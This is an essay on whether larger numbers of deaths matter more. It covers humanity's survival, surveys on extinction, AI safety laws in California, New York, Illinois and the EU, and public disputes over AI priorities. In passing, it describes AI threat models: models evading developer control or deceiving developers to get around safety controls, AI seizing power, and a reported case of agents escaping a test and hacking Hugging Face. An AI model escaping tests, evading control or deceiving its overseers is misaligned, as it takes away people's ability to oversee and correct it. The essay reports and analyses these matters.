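In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) compares two reasons to keep humanity going. One is to maximize the number of happy lives. The other, which he prefers, is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and that the right response to this value is to sustain it. People often feel this way about languages. Someone who loves Welsh wants it to survive, but needn't think that twice as many speakers would make it twice as valuable.

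Something might be valuable even if its loss harms nobody, though this may seem strange. *The ethics of species extinctions* describes a famous example by the philosopher Richard Sylvan, in which the last person on Earth painlessly destroys every animal and plant he can. This seems wrong even though no other human is left to suffer from it. Animals may have something to lose, so a clearer example would have him destroy only paintings. Many people would still think he shouldn't do it.

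Frick's view needs some limit, because it would be hard to welcome humanity's survival if every future life were miserable. It is also unclear what has to survive. According to *‘Humanity’*, Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but doesn't give a positive answer. Most people seem to mean more by "humanity" than everyone who happens to be alive.

Setiya cares about the future too, but objects to the longtermists' arithmetic. In *The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya writes that if 8 trillion people could still be born, a utilitarian should choose a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk over saving a million people today, and should even kill a million people to achieve that cut if this had no other bad effects.

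In his book *Life Is Hard* (2022), Setiya suggests that human history could have meaning if people slowly made it more just. Extinction now would end that history with many injustices unrepaired. This is a reason to want human history to continue, regardless of how many people will be part of it.

### Can a follower of Taurek agree?

Taurek accepts that damage to the *Pietà* can matter without being bad for the *Pietà*. A follower of Taurek could value human history and culture in the same way and still refuse to treat individual people as items in a collection. She would have trouble calling extinction simply worse, since he can't make sense of "worse" without reference to some person or purpose. But many people do have the purpose of keeping humanity going.

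The difficulty is that humanity can't survive unless people do. Suppose a disaster has killed nearly everyone, and a rescuer can reach either a boat with one person or a boat with 500. Only the 500 could continue the species. If she saves them for that reason, they might complain that she is treating them as breeding stock, which is close to Taurek's objection to counting lives.

However, Taurek lets the owner of the drug save David just because she likes him. If affection for one man is a good enough reason, affection for humanity seems to be one too. The rescuer can care about each of the 500 for their own sake and let her hopes for humanity decide where she goes. But this only permits her choice and doesn't require it, and someone who believed in equal chances would still tell her to toss a coin.

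If the boats instead held 500 and 5,000 people, and either group could continue the species, humanity's survival would give her no reason to choose the larger group.

### How much may people sacrifice for it?

Most people would rescue a stranger from a burning museum before the *Pietà*. Humanity's survival is surely more important than a statue, but it isn't obvious how many deaths protecting it would justify. Suppose Arthur's research would lower the risk of extinction by one in two million. If he multiplies value by probability, he can justify funding the research instead of the ten operations only if he thinks humanity's survival is worth at least 20 million lives. Frick's view gives him no way to check that figure, and a strict numbers skeptic would reject the comparison.

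People sometimes pay for such values with money that could save lives. Governments fund museums and protect rare birds while patients wait for treatment. If that is acceptable, they can presumably also spend something on humanity's survival for its own sake. But this argument supports a modest budget more easily than it supports putting survival before everything else.

On Frick's view, the value needn't grow with the number of people, but it might grow with time. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity* that people prefer a smaller population that lasts longer, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner. But if each additional century is worth as much as the last, adding up centuries produces very large totals, just as adding up lives does, and a tiny chance of another billion years could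 again outweigh almost anything.

If the value of humanity's survival doesn't grow with time, it is hard to say what preventing extinction achieves, since humanity will die out eventually. The philosopher James Lenman has argued that, from an impersonal point of view, it is hard to see why extinction would be better later than sooner. Setiya's idea of an unfinished story offers an answer, because an early end could be a tragedy even if a much later one wouldn't be. But people would have to judge how much of the story is left, and they could easily disagree.

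The value of humanity's continuation can't replace concern for the people alive today. Suppose 10,000 people could survive any AI catastrophe in a sealed shelter and later rebuild. If only humanity's continuation mattered, building the shelter would be almost as good as preventing the catastrophe. Hardly anyone would accept that, because the shelter would save just one person in 800,000.

### What do people think about extinction?

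Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst, which were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. People who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

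They also randomly assigned some participants to other versions. One was about zebras, and another replaced death with sterilization. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, humanity would have a long and wonderful future if it survived. The table shows how many people thought the second step was greater.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
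|---|---|---|
| Deaths, with no prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Parfit was right about what most people would say. With today's population, the first step would kill 6.4 billion people and the second 1.6 billion, so the majority answered as we would expect of people who count deaths and ignore the future. If that was their reasoning, most people disagree with both Taurek and the longtermists, but the survey didn't ask for their reasons.

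The zebra result fits Frick's view better. People seem more ready to see a species as worth preserving when they aren't thinking about human victims. The sterilization version is close to Scheffler's childless world, and most people still didn't judge the second step to be greater. That is awkward for his view, although participants weren't asked to imagine living in that world. In the American sample, the difference between this version and the unprompted one was also small enough to be due to chance.

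The reminder may have worked partly by hinting at which answer the researchers wanted. Schubert and colleagues suggest that more people might agree with Parfit if they thought harder, since those who did better on a test of resisting quick, wrong answers were somewhat more likely to agree. But doing well on that test isn't the same as having good moral judgment. Of 28 people who already considered existential risk the most important cause, 24 agreed with Parfit without a prompt. They may have chosen the cause because they agreed with him, so this doesn't show that expertise leads people to his view.

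Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how much people would prioritize preventing extinction, but didn't repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first resembles Parfit's reason about achievements and doesn't require adding up lives.

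The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for extinction to be society's highest priority. Those probabilities correspond to 400 million and 2.4 billion expected deaths among people alive today. Of the people who considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that it should be the highest priority, but when a separate group ranked eight issues, it came sixth, behind homelessness and law and order.

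The team then tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered an event that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but didn't change how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. In another experiment, a 10- to 15-minute lesson in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change priorities either.

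So people probably don't set priorities by calculating expected deaths. Coleman and colleagues say people may care more about relieving present suffering, which would be a moral disagreement rather than a failure to multiply. The answers also seem to depend on how the survey is set up. On the same scale, the untrained group in the second experiment leaned toward present problems, while both groups in the first leaned slightly toward preventing extinction. All of these surveys date from 2022 to 2024, and opinions may have changed since.

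### Would people toss a coin?

Few people seem to share Taurek's preference for a coin toss. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (2016), Arora, Savulescu and colleagues asked members of the public, mostly Americans, whether to send a lifeboat to five people or to one. Of the 90 who answered, 88 chose the five and two would have tossed a coin. The Moral Machine experiment was an online study of what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports that saving more people was the second strongest preference worldwide in that study, after saving humans over animals.

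People are much more willing to toss a coin when the difference is small. Two-thirds of Arora and colleagues' participants would toss a coin between a newborn expected to live 40 years and one expected to live 41. In *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a survey of 763 people in Britain, about half would toss a coin between a patient with a 49% chance of survival and one with a 51% chance. These answers seem to fit the moderate view that only large differences should decide who lives. But the choices were between two individuals, so they don't show how people would choose between a group of 49 and a group of 51.

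Arora and colleagues say that surveys like theirs can't prove a moral conclusion, though they can help people test their principles against their judgments about cases. The lifeboat result makes it hard for a skeptic to claim that ordinary opinion supports her. But respondents were asked what they would choose, not what a rescuer must do. Some of the 88 may think that someone who saved the one person would do nothing wrong, as the simple version of Taurek's view implies.

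## How do AI laws and company rules count deaths now?

Legislators writing AI laws have had to decide how many deaths bring a danger within the rules. Three American states have chosen "more than 50" people killed or seriously injured, while in the European Union a single death can be enough.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It was the first law of its kind in the country, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin. The law applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

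The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
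- Without meaningful human supervision, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk of 51 serious injuries or enough property damage meets this definition even if nobody would die. The threshold determines which dangers a large developer has to plan for. The developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new model.

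The law sets a much lower threshold for reporting. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Losing control of a model counts as one if even one person is injured or killed. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can also count, even if nobody is hurt, if it happens outside a test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

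New York and Illinois have adopted almost the same definitions. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both give developers 72 hours to report an incident. New York's law will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's will take effect the same day, though companies will have until 2028 to publish their frameworks and hire outside auditors.

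None of the three laws ranks one catastrophic risk above another. They put a risk of killing 51 people in the same category as a risk of killing everyone, and none of them multiplies deaths by probability. But the legislatures of California and New York both wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Although this statement of purpose imposes no duty, it suggests the legislatures thought larger risks call for more care.

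### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

The states let companies set some of the thresholds themselves. A large developer must define when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may use several tiers. These thresholds concern what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon, so a model can reach one before anybody has been hurt. If the company materially changes its framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

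The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set a much higher threshold than the states do, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A framework built only around that definition would leave out an attack that killed 60 people, even though California requires large developers to plan for one.

A company's own thresholds also have legal force. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and the law sets no amount per death.

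### One death in Europe

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to "the death of a person" or other listed harms, with no threshold like 50. The other harms include serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. *AI Act Incident Notification* interprets the word "any" in this definition to mean that one of these harms is enough and that they have no order of severity.

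Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk AI systems generally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident. They have at most 10 days if someone dies, but only two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or involves a "widespread infringement". An infringement can count as widespread if the same unlawful practice harms people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. This test is based on the number of countries rather than the number of people affected, and it doesn't require a death.

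The EU probably requires power failures to be reported sooner than deaths because a power failure can go on doing damage while regulators wait for the report, not because it considers a power failure worse.

The AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The definition doesn't require multiplying the two, as a calculation of expected deaths would, and it leaves open whether a harm is more severe when more people suffer it. The Act's definition of "systemic risk", which covers the most capable general-purpose models, refers to effects on public health and "society as a whole" but doesn't give a number of deaths.

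### Sixty deaths, scattered or together

Suppose a large company's frontier model runs a popular chatbot. Over a year, 60 users die in separate incidents after following the chatbot's dangerous medical advice. In another case, someone uses the same model to make nerve gas and kills 60 people in a railway station.

| Rule | 60 separate deaths after bad advice | 60 deaths in one gas attack |
|---|---|---|
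| California | No report required | Report within 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | No report required | Report within 72 hours |
| EU duty for models with systemic risk | Up to 60 serious incidents to report | One serious incident to report |

The American entries for the attack assume that the model's help made a material difference and that the attacker couldn't have found much the same information elsewhere. If more people were in imminent danger, the company would have only 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority.

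Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which an ordinary chatbot may not be, so the EU entries depend on a separate duty. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report any serious incident to the EU's AI Office. The company would still have to learn of the 60 users' deaths and connect them to the chatbot, which is much harder than connecting a gas attack to the model that helped plan it.

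The American laws don't cover the chatbot deaths, because each incident killed only one person and because bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the laws list. Even if a hospital followed the chatbot's advice and 60 patients died at once, the laws probably still wouldn't apply, because bad medical advice isn't on the list.

A different example isolates the effect of the number of victims per incident. Suppose 60 murderers each use the model to make a chemical weapon, and each kills one person. Expert-level help with a chemical weapon is on the list, but no single incident comes near 50 victims. The company would not have to report any of these deaths, though it would have to report the gas attack.

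If a model escaped its developer's control and killed 60 people one at a time, the developer would have to report every death, but no single incident would have more than 50 victims. None of the three laws defines "single incident", though, so a state's lawyers could argue that the escape was one incident and that all 60 deaths arose from it.

The American duty to plan therefore favors preventing disasters that kill many people at once. Curran's argument about separate and shared risks supported the opposite priority, because a funder who rejects aggregation has more reason to prevent scattered deaths that are almost certain to happen.

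Simply counting deaths wouldn't lead to the American rule either, because someone who counts deaths would have no reason to ignore those that happen in separate accidents. Moreno compares 10,000 car accidents that each kill one person with a single accident that kills one other person. Although she rejects aggregation, she admits that denying that the 10,000 deaths are worse seems very counterintuitive.

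### Why 50?

The history of the figure suggests that 50 has no special moral meaning. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's original law also used 100 deaths until amendments brought it into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A disaster that killed 75 people would be covered only by the later versions. Bargaining and a wish for matching rules explain this change better than a new view of how bad 75 deaths are.

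The property threshold doesn't look like a moral exchange rate either. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million per life, so 51 deaths come to $510 million, about half of the $1 billion in property damage that would also meet the definition.

Other limits in these laws are about practicality or jurisdiction. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, so a frontier developer with revenue of $400 million doesn't have to publish a framework, even if its model could cause as many deaths as a larger company's. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These limits don't imply that deaths caused by small companies or federal agencies matter less.

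Europe has a similar exception. Providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, don't have to report deaths under Article 73. This makes sense if medical device law already covers those deaths, and the AI Act makes a comparable exception for providers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Faulty AI devices could therefore kill many patients without any deaths being reported under Article 73, though regulators might learn of all of them in another way.

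Legislators may also have thought that ordinary law deals with a single death better than with a disaster. After one death, the family can sue and the company can usually pay what it owes. A company that killed a million people could never pay for the damage, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. New York's RAISE Act leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so the families of the chatbot's users could still bring any claims those laws allow. Neither they nor the families of people killed in the gas attack could sue under the Act itself.

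This is a good reason to make companies plan for very large disasters, and a numbers skeptic can accept it because each person needs more protection in advance against a danger that courts can do little about afterward. Someone who counts deaths can accept the same law because planning for large disasters may save more lives per hour of paperwork. They would disagree only if the company had to choose between preventing a disaster that kills 60 people and preventing one that kills 60,000, and none of these laws tells it how to choose.

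### Organs and ventilators

Some medical rules involve that kind of choice, because giving scarce treatment to one patient can mean two others go without. Besides Eurotransplant, Moreno cites the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network in the United States. She says its policy in effect gives people who need two organs a better chance of being saved than people who need one.

If she is right, the American policy doesn't maximize the number of lives saved. It doesn't follow Taurek either, because a rescuer who wanted to give everyone an equal chance would have no reason to favor the patient who needs more organs. The policy may reflect medical urgency. Someone who needs only a kidney can often stay alive on dialysis, while a person who also needs a liver may die within weeks. The two patients then face unequal harms, so even someone who counts lives could put the second patient first.

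Eurotransplant's equal treatment of the two groups is closer to what a skeptic would want. Moreno describes its waiting list as a kind of natural lottery, because chance largely determines when people fall ill and join it. But a patient with a good doctor nearby will probably join sooner than an equally sick patient without one.

Germany's 2022 triage law required doctors to allocate scarce intensive care by each patient's current, short-term chance of survival. Moreno thinks it gave all three patients in her ventilator example an equal chance, including the one who needs the machine for twice as long. Doctors could still favor a patient who was more likely to survive, so the law had them compare individuals without counting them, much as Otsuka's skeptic does. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down the triage rules in 2025 because the federal parliament had no power to make them. The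 ruling therefore doesn't settle whether doctors should save the larger number.

People can support rules like these without being numbers skeptics. They may think that the state should normally save as many people as it can, but that a hospital shouldn't turn someone away for being sicker or slower to recover than other patients. A government could use a waiting list for organs and still send its only rescue helicopter to the larger of two groups.

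## Is the public dispute over AI priorities a dispute about numbers?

People who argue in public about AI priorities rarely say that five deaths are no worse than one. Someone who wants governments to work on present harms rather than extinction could believe that, but she could also think that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that people who may never exist don't count. She might distrust the companies and donors who warn about extinction, or worry that their warnings take attention away from people who need help now. Unless she denies that the number of deaths matters, she and a supporter of AI safety may agree about how much it matters and disagree about something else.

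### How likely is a catastrophe?

Many critics don't expect AI to kill everyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that the idea was "very unlikely and speculative" (quoted in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). Marcus wrote much the same in September 2026. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one AI expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) answered that the current approach doesn't lead to general AI at all.

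Thorstad objects in more detail to the expectation that AI systems will seize power because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that money also helps with most goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it, not just that they would find it useful. Thorstad says doubts about this may make work on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive, and he can say so without denying that more deaths are worse.

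Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They found 7,526 pairs of contradictory optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. On average, about 40% of the root disagreements in a pair were about causes, such as whether many good AI systems could contain a bad one. Forecasts accounted for 26%, present facts for 19%, and values for only 11%. For example, Yann LeCun thinks people can manage the risk and Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence forever, but both treat extinction as unacceptable.

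However, these guests were mostly arguing about whether AI is dangerous, not about whether to first help the people it already harms. Values probably matter more in the second argument, so the 11% figure may be too low for it.

### What future people could be used to justify

Other critics object to the enormous totals of future lives. Torres, a former longtermist, calls longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. Torres worries that people who expect a nearly infinite amount of future good could use it to excuse much worse things than indifference. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary makes the same point, crediting Torres, and says the reasoning could justify steps that kill millions of people now.

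Both articles cite a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He argued that rich countries produce more innovation, so saving a life there could be "substantially more important" for the future than saving one in a poor country. According to Crary, he later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are worth more in themselves and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first.

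His argument shows how counting future people can change the importance of saving someone alive today. A person who counted only the living, and all of them equally, would reject it. So would Taurek, who thinks people should not rank strangers by their usefulness. The critics can therefore object to it without taking a side on whether the numbers count.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose work inspired the effective altruism movement, adds up well-being but still disagrees with the longtermists. Crary quotes him as doubting that humanity is at a uniquely important moment. Singer thinks that if it is, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future, and if it isn't, those people will still be better off.

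### Who decides which dangers come first?

Gebru's main objection is about power. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2023 she called extinction warnings a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), she and Torres trace the race to build human-level AI to several linked ideologies, including longtermism, and say these ideologies have roots in eugenics. They would rather companies build systems for specific tasks, which engineers can test properly.

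Others share her suspicion. One expert in the 2025 survey thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations" rather than evil AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihoods people in rich countries overlook when they call extinction the most important risk. Crary complains that private foundations can shape public life with money that voters might otherwise have controlled through taxes.

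A company might exaggerate a danger to make its product sound powerful, but the danger could still be real, and many people who share the concern have no stake in an AI company. The objection is stronger when it is about who has the authority to set priorities. Even if a billionaire's foundation could save more lives than a parliament would with the same money, citizens could reasonably object to letting the foundation choose which dangers their country prepares for. They could object whether or not they think larger numbers of deaths should count for more.

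### Crary and the "huge numbers" already dying

Crary comes closer than the other critics to rejecting the arithmetic. She objects to judging outcomes from what Singer, following Henry Sidgwick, calls "the point of view of the universe", as if someone outside human life could measure everyone's well-being and compare the totals. She thinks philosophers create the problem of comparing populations of different sizes by starting from this viewpoint.

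Crary objects that abstract calculations hide injustice. For instance, they can count the 1,000 people killed by a flood without showing that earlier injustices had left those people with nowhere safer to live. This objection differs from Taurek's question, "worse for whom?", though the two can sound alike.

She also criticizes longtermists for treating it as relatively unimportant that "huge numbers" of people are already dying or losing their homes because of climate change. If numbers didn't matter, a single death from climate change would make her complaint just as strong. She could reply that the number is evidence, since one death might be an accident but thousands of deaths among the same groups suggest an injustice. That is a fair point, but she probably doesn't mention huge numbers only as evidence.

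On the most plausible reading, Crary rejects calculations about trillions of possible people but still thinks it is worse when more people die. Many other critics could hold the same view. A critic who tells a government to act because AI is harming millions of people today can't also say that the number of people extinction would kill is irrelevant. To put present harms first, that critic would have to argue that extinction is unlikely, or that present harms are more unjust or easier to prevent.

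### From multiplying lives to everyone dying

Supporters of AI safety have sometimes relied openly on adding up lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to campaign about the dangers of superintelligence, defended this reasoning in several blog posts. In "One Life Against the World" (2007), he objected to the saying that whoever saves one life saves the whole world, because saving two lives is better than saving one. In "Circular Altruism" (2008), he advised readers to "shut up and multiply". He preferred a 90% chance of saving 500 people to saving 400 for certain, because the gamble saves 450 people on average.

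He also applied this to tiny harms. In "Torture vs. Dust Specks" (2007), he asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for 50 years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. He answered that the specks would be worse. By the same reasoning, a bystander should leave the man on the railway track to die if stopping the train would delay enough passengers.

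Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, make a case that doesn't depend on giving more weight to larger numbers of deaths. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. A reader who believes all three has a reason to want the technology stopped even if she cares only about her own life. A critical review in Lawfare raises questions about how likely the disaster is, namely how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

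In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter opens with a warning that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (text in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They want a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

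A person can support this request without counting anyone who hasn't been born. For example, thezvi welcomed the letter because it raised his hope that "we will manage to not die". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also had a reason that concerns people alive now. After his company's AI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, he said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories may still care a lot about later generations, and the letter mentions "a dramatically better future".

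Some defenders do count deaths, but only among people alive today. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) compares the seven astronauts who died on the space shuttle Challenger with the eight billion people AI might kill. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable extinction risk of about one in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per airline flight.

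A numbers skeptic could accept that limit, because if each airline passenger deserves that much protection, so does each person whom AI might kill. Someone who adds up deaths might want a much lower limit, because a one-in-10-million risk of extinction means 800 expected deaths. A shuttle flight with seven people aboard and the engineers' estimated one-in-100 chance of disaster means 0.07 expected deaths.

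### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument in two steps. First, critics claim that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Second, they claim that these effects keep people from dealing with the harm AI does now.

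The team found little evidence for most of this. Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than fear of extinction. California's governor had vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk while signing others about deepfakes. That example is out of date now that California has passed SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk, but a state can pass both kinds of law in any case.

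They concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning training data can reduce bias but may do little to keep a more advanced system under control. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so critics may want an independent assessment. The team also observes that interest in present harms has held steady or grown, but it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

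Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to make them sound alike.

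Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
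|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An adjusted p-value below 0.05 is the usual sign that a difference isn't just chance, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Only the first row meets that threshold, and it shows slightly more concern about present harms. The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just misses the threshold. There was no such fall in the third study, which was larger.

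*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing these results as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The studies measured people's opinions just after they read a few headlines. A government can't spend the same money on two dangers, even if people rate both nine out of ten. Extinction also did much worse in Coleman and colleagues' surveys when people had to rank it against other issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

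Institutions sometimes drop one concern for another. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias, for example, though its new focus was security rather than extinction alone. Donors have also funded both sides of the dispute. Thorstad says the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk, somewhat more than the foundations behind Humanity AI promised. Neither sum shows what the donors would have funded otherwise.

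Even proof that attention to extinction takes attention away from other problems wouldn't show that the priorities were wrong. A doctor is right to leave a patient with a broken wrist waiting while she treats a heart attack. Critics also need a reason to think that extinction deserves less attention, and the reason they usually give is that it is unlikely. Mitchell, for example, calls extinction very unlikely just before she complains that it takes the focus away from more important things.

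### When counting favors present harms

People who set priorities by adding up lives don't always put extinction first. Suppose a funder can prevent 100 deaths from faulty medical AI this year, or spend the same money on research that would remove 1% of the risk of extinction, whatever that risk is.

| Chance of extinction without the research | Expected lives saved among 8 billion people |
|---|---|
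| 10% | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 80 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.8 |

Two funders who agree on how to count deaths could therefore choose different programs. A funder who puts the chance of extinction below about one in 800,000 should prevent the 100 deaths. If she also counted the 10¹⁵ future people in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, she would choose the research even in the bottom row. This helps explain why critics who doubt the danger also attack the estimates of how many people will live in the future.

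Critics who prioritize harms like biased loan decisions may need to add up people's losses even more than those who fear extinction do. Someone who would stop a train to save one man on the track, however many passengers that delayed, can't say that a million unfair loan decisions outweigh one death by number alone.

She could appeal to justice instead. A bank that refuses people because of their race wrongs every one of them, and a government shouldn't let its agencies do the same to even one person. This reason to act doesn't depend on how many people suffer, and it would remain even if AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone. But a government can't work out from it how much to spend on preventing discrimination when the same money could save lives.
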